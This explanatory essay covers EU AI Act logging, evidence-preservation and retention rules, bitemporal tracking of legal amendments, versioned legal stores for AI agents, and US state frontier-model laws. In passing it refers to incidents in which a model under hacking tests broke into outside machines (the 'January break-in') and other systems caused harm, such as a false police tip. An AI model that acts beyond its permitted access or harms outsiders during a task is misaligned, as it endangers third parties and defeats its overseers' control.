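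Article 73 also protects evidence. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider may not perform "any investigation which involves altering the AI system" in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule is useful, but the provider could still overwrite the system prompt as soon as it has sent the notice. The rule also refers to investigations, so it may not cover a routine update or an urgent fix.

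Preserving evidence should not require leaving a dangerous system running. A provider could quickly save the checkpoint, prompt and settings before applying a fix, but the article does not require this.

Regulators can fill some of the gap by ordering a company to keep its records. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises most systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI built into the largest online platforms. Since the amendment, it can order those companies to retain any data it considers necessary to assess compliance. Like an incident hold, the order cannot recover anything the company has already deleted. The AI Office can impose a fine up to five years after an infringement, but the logs may be gone after six months.

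### Standards for logging

A company that follows a harmonised standard (one the EU has formally recognised) is presumed to comply with the requirements of the Act that the standard covers. A harmonised standard for logging would settle which events are relevant. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been drafting ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging, and by 2025 they had a draft for national bodies to vote on. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC planned to adopt it. In July 2026 the EU still cited the late arrival of standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

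In the meantime, companies can consult a guide from Spain's AI regulator, AESIA, written while the harmonised standards were pending. It refers to ISO/IEC 42001 on management systems and ISO/IEC 23894 on risk management, neither of which defines a log format. Sharif's draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force defines one, but following it gives a company no presumption of compliance.

Guidance on incidents has also been late. The Act required the European Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but *AI Act* (2025), a Commission consultation notice, announced a draft and a reporting template on 26 September. The amended law gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for monitoring systems after sale, three months before the first high-risk duties start.

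### The same day in two versions of the law

The Act took force on 1 August 2024, with later start dates for most duties. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the Commission proposed its package of changes on 19 November 2025. The amending law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took force three days later. In a bitemporal table, the logging duty looks like this:

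| Row | Systems | Valid from | Valid to | Recorded from | Recorded to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | Listed uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | open | 1 August 2024 | 27 July 2026 |
| E | Regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | open | 1 August 2024 | 27 July 2026 |
| F | Listed uses (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 | open | 27 July 2026 | open |
| G | Regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 | open | 27 July 2026 | open |

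A query for the duty that applies on 1 September 2026 returns row D if it uses the records as they stood on 15 June 2026, so providers of systems for the listed uses must have automatic logging. With the records as they stood on 15 August 2026, the same query returns no rows, and nobody has to comply with Article 12 yet.

In the refund case, staff recorded a change after it had taken effect. Here the EU changed a date that was still in the future, so the duty in row D never applied. The row is worth keeping because people acted on the date it records. The IAPP article, written before the amendment, advised companies to plan for the 2026 date unless legislators formally changed the law. A reviewer with only today's text might think that advice was wrong, or wonder why a company had rushed to install logging that spring.

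The rows above use the day each version became law as recorded time, but other dates are possible. A database that loaded the amendment on publication would start rows F and G on 24 July, and for three days it would need to show that the old dates were still legally in force. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues kept both dates in their test of VeriWeave for a similar reason, because some cases would otherwise have been judged by rules that were not yet enforceable.

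The start date of the incident-reporting duty is harder to determine. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives it as 2 August 2026, and according to the law firm Steptoe, duties that the amendment does not specifically address keep their original dates. A query for 1 September 2026 therefore returns a duty to report incidents, whether it uses the records as they stood in June or in August.

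In practice, the duty probably applied to no system that day. Under the amended Article 111, the Act's high-risk rules cover a system that was on the market before their new start date in December 2027 only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This condition applies to every system on the market in September 2026, so an investigator who read only Article 73 would be misled about whether the duty applied.

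Under Article 111, a provider's duties also depend on when it changes a system's design. Under the new rules, a provider that first sold a hiring tool in October 2027 can keep selling it unchanged without meeting the high-risk requirements. If it significantly redesigns the tool in January 2028, it must meet them all. The provider would therefore have an incentive to record the redesign as November 2027. An outsider who had saved the log's top hash in December 2027 could detect the backdated entry. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

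### Legal texts stored as dated versions

*Deterministic Legal Agents* (de Martim, 2025) describes how an AI agent could query SAT-Graph, a store of laws that keeps every version. SAT-Graph represents each law as a hierarchy of chapters, articles and paragraphs. Each item has dated versions, and each amendment is a separate event linked to the versions it created or ended.

Ordinary search software for language models retrieves the passages worded most like the question. Old and new versions of an article are usually worded almost identically, so the software can return a superseded rule as current law. Letting the agent write its own database queries is also risky, because a query that omits the date filter still returns a plausible result.

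De Martim instead gives the agent a fixed set of operations. For the question about logging, a run might go as follows:

1. The agent turns the question into a plan.
2. It searches for "automatic logging duty" and gets a ranked list of candidates, including Article 12.
3. Once it has chosen an article, it requests the version valid on 1 September 2026.
4. It requests the surrounding section and chapter, and the amendments that produced the current text.
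5. It writes the answer, and the system keeps a log of every operation.

The language model can make mistakes in the first, second and last steps. The lookups in between always give the same result for the same article, date and store contents. An investigator who disagrees with the answer can see which version the agent used.

The AI Act would be a demanding test because the EU postponed Article 12 in 2026 without changing its text. It changed Article 113, which sets the start dates for whole sections of the Act. A store that tracked only the wording of each article would show Article 12 as unchanged since 2024, and the agent would miss the postponement unless the store also linked Article 113 to the sections whose dates it sets.

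The answer also depends on the contents of the store. An agent that answered correctly in June would give a different answer in August, because someone would have added the amendment. Reproducing the June answer requires either a copy of the store from June or a recorded date on each entry. De Martim's paper specifies and illustrates the method but doesn't test it, so it contains no evidence on how often agents following the method choose the right version.

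### The six-month minimum and the January run

The six-month minimum for keeping logs would have been long enough for only one of the three incidents that Anthropic was slow to discover, the false police tip. A company that kept logs for exactly six months would have deleted the logs of the January break-in, which Anthropic found in August, and the earliest conversations from the classifier gap.

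Six months is the minimum. Articles 19 and 26 require a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and a regulator could argue that the period should be longer when harms from that purpose appear slowly. For instance, people might discover that a hiring tool is unfair only after a year of rejected applicants. But the text gives no method for choosing a longer period, and a company that picks six months can defend that choice more easily.

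The high-risk rules would not have covered the January run even if they had been in force. Anthropic was testing the hacking ability of an unreleased model, which is not one of the listed uses. Article 2 also excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, apart from certain tests in real-world conditions. That provision is unchanged in the marked-up Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026). Article 55 separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to document and report serious incidents, but it sets no period for keeping logs.

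This exclusion is a serious gap for agents. The break-ins of 2026 showed that a system under test can harm outsiders, which the drafters presumably assumed was impossible. A retention rule could instead depend on whether a system had access to outside machines, although in the January case Anthropic did not know the system had such access.

### Three US state laws

California, New York and Illinois regulate the developers of the most advanced models, however those models are used, so their laws are more relevant to the incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI than the EU's high-risk rules are. Each state requires large developers to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how they assess and limit severe risks. Frameworks, like laws, can change, so an investigator will want the version that applied on the day of an incident.

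California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the public record can lag behind the company's practice by a month. The law does not expressly require the developer to keep the old version online, but it does require the developer to keep redacted text for five years.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 was stricter on this point. It would have made developers keep an unredacted copy of their safety protocol, with the dates of all revisions, until five years after they stopped deploying the model. The governor signed the law that December after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's, so the retention clause should be checked against the text that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

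California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York will give them 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, adds annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor examining the previous year in 2028 needs every version of the framework that applied during that year, so audits give companies a reason to keep old versions.

### Objections about cost

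In July 2025 more than 40 European executives, including those of Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause in the Act. The amending law partly supports their case. Its preamble states that compliance was a heavier burden than expected because standards and national authorities were late, and that keeping the old date would significantly increase costs.

Late standards are a good reason to delay formal assessments, since an assessor needs something to assess against, but a weaker reason to delay keeping logs. At the cloud prices used earlier, storing a million long agent runs for six months, with each piece of text saved once, would cost about $110. Deciding what to log, reviewing it for personal data and writing the documentation cost much more, and a company might have to redo some of that work when the standards arrive. The EU could have required providers and deployers,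 from August 2026, to keep whatever logs their systems already produced, and postponed only the rules on what those logs must contain.

Companies in regulated industries also object to reporting the same event twice. The Act already limits this. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the Commission's draft guidance would have operators with equivalent duties, such as those running critical infrastructure, report only violations of fundamental rights under the Act. The amendment goes further and lets the Commission limit several duties, including logging and document retention, for products whose own safety laws offer equal protection. An investigator could then find that a medical device and a hiring tool log different things, which is acceptable only if the product law preserves the same evidence.

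Small companies can use a simplified form for technical documentation. It should still include the version history, because that is easy to record at the time and very hard to reconstruct later.

Privacy is a better argument against long retention. Logs from a hiring or credit system contain details about people who never agreed to the storage, and the Act lets data protection law shorten the six-month minimum. But rejected applicants may need those logs to prove discrimination. Tiered retention would help, but the company would need to decide in advance which details an applicant's claim is likely to depend on.
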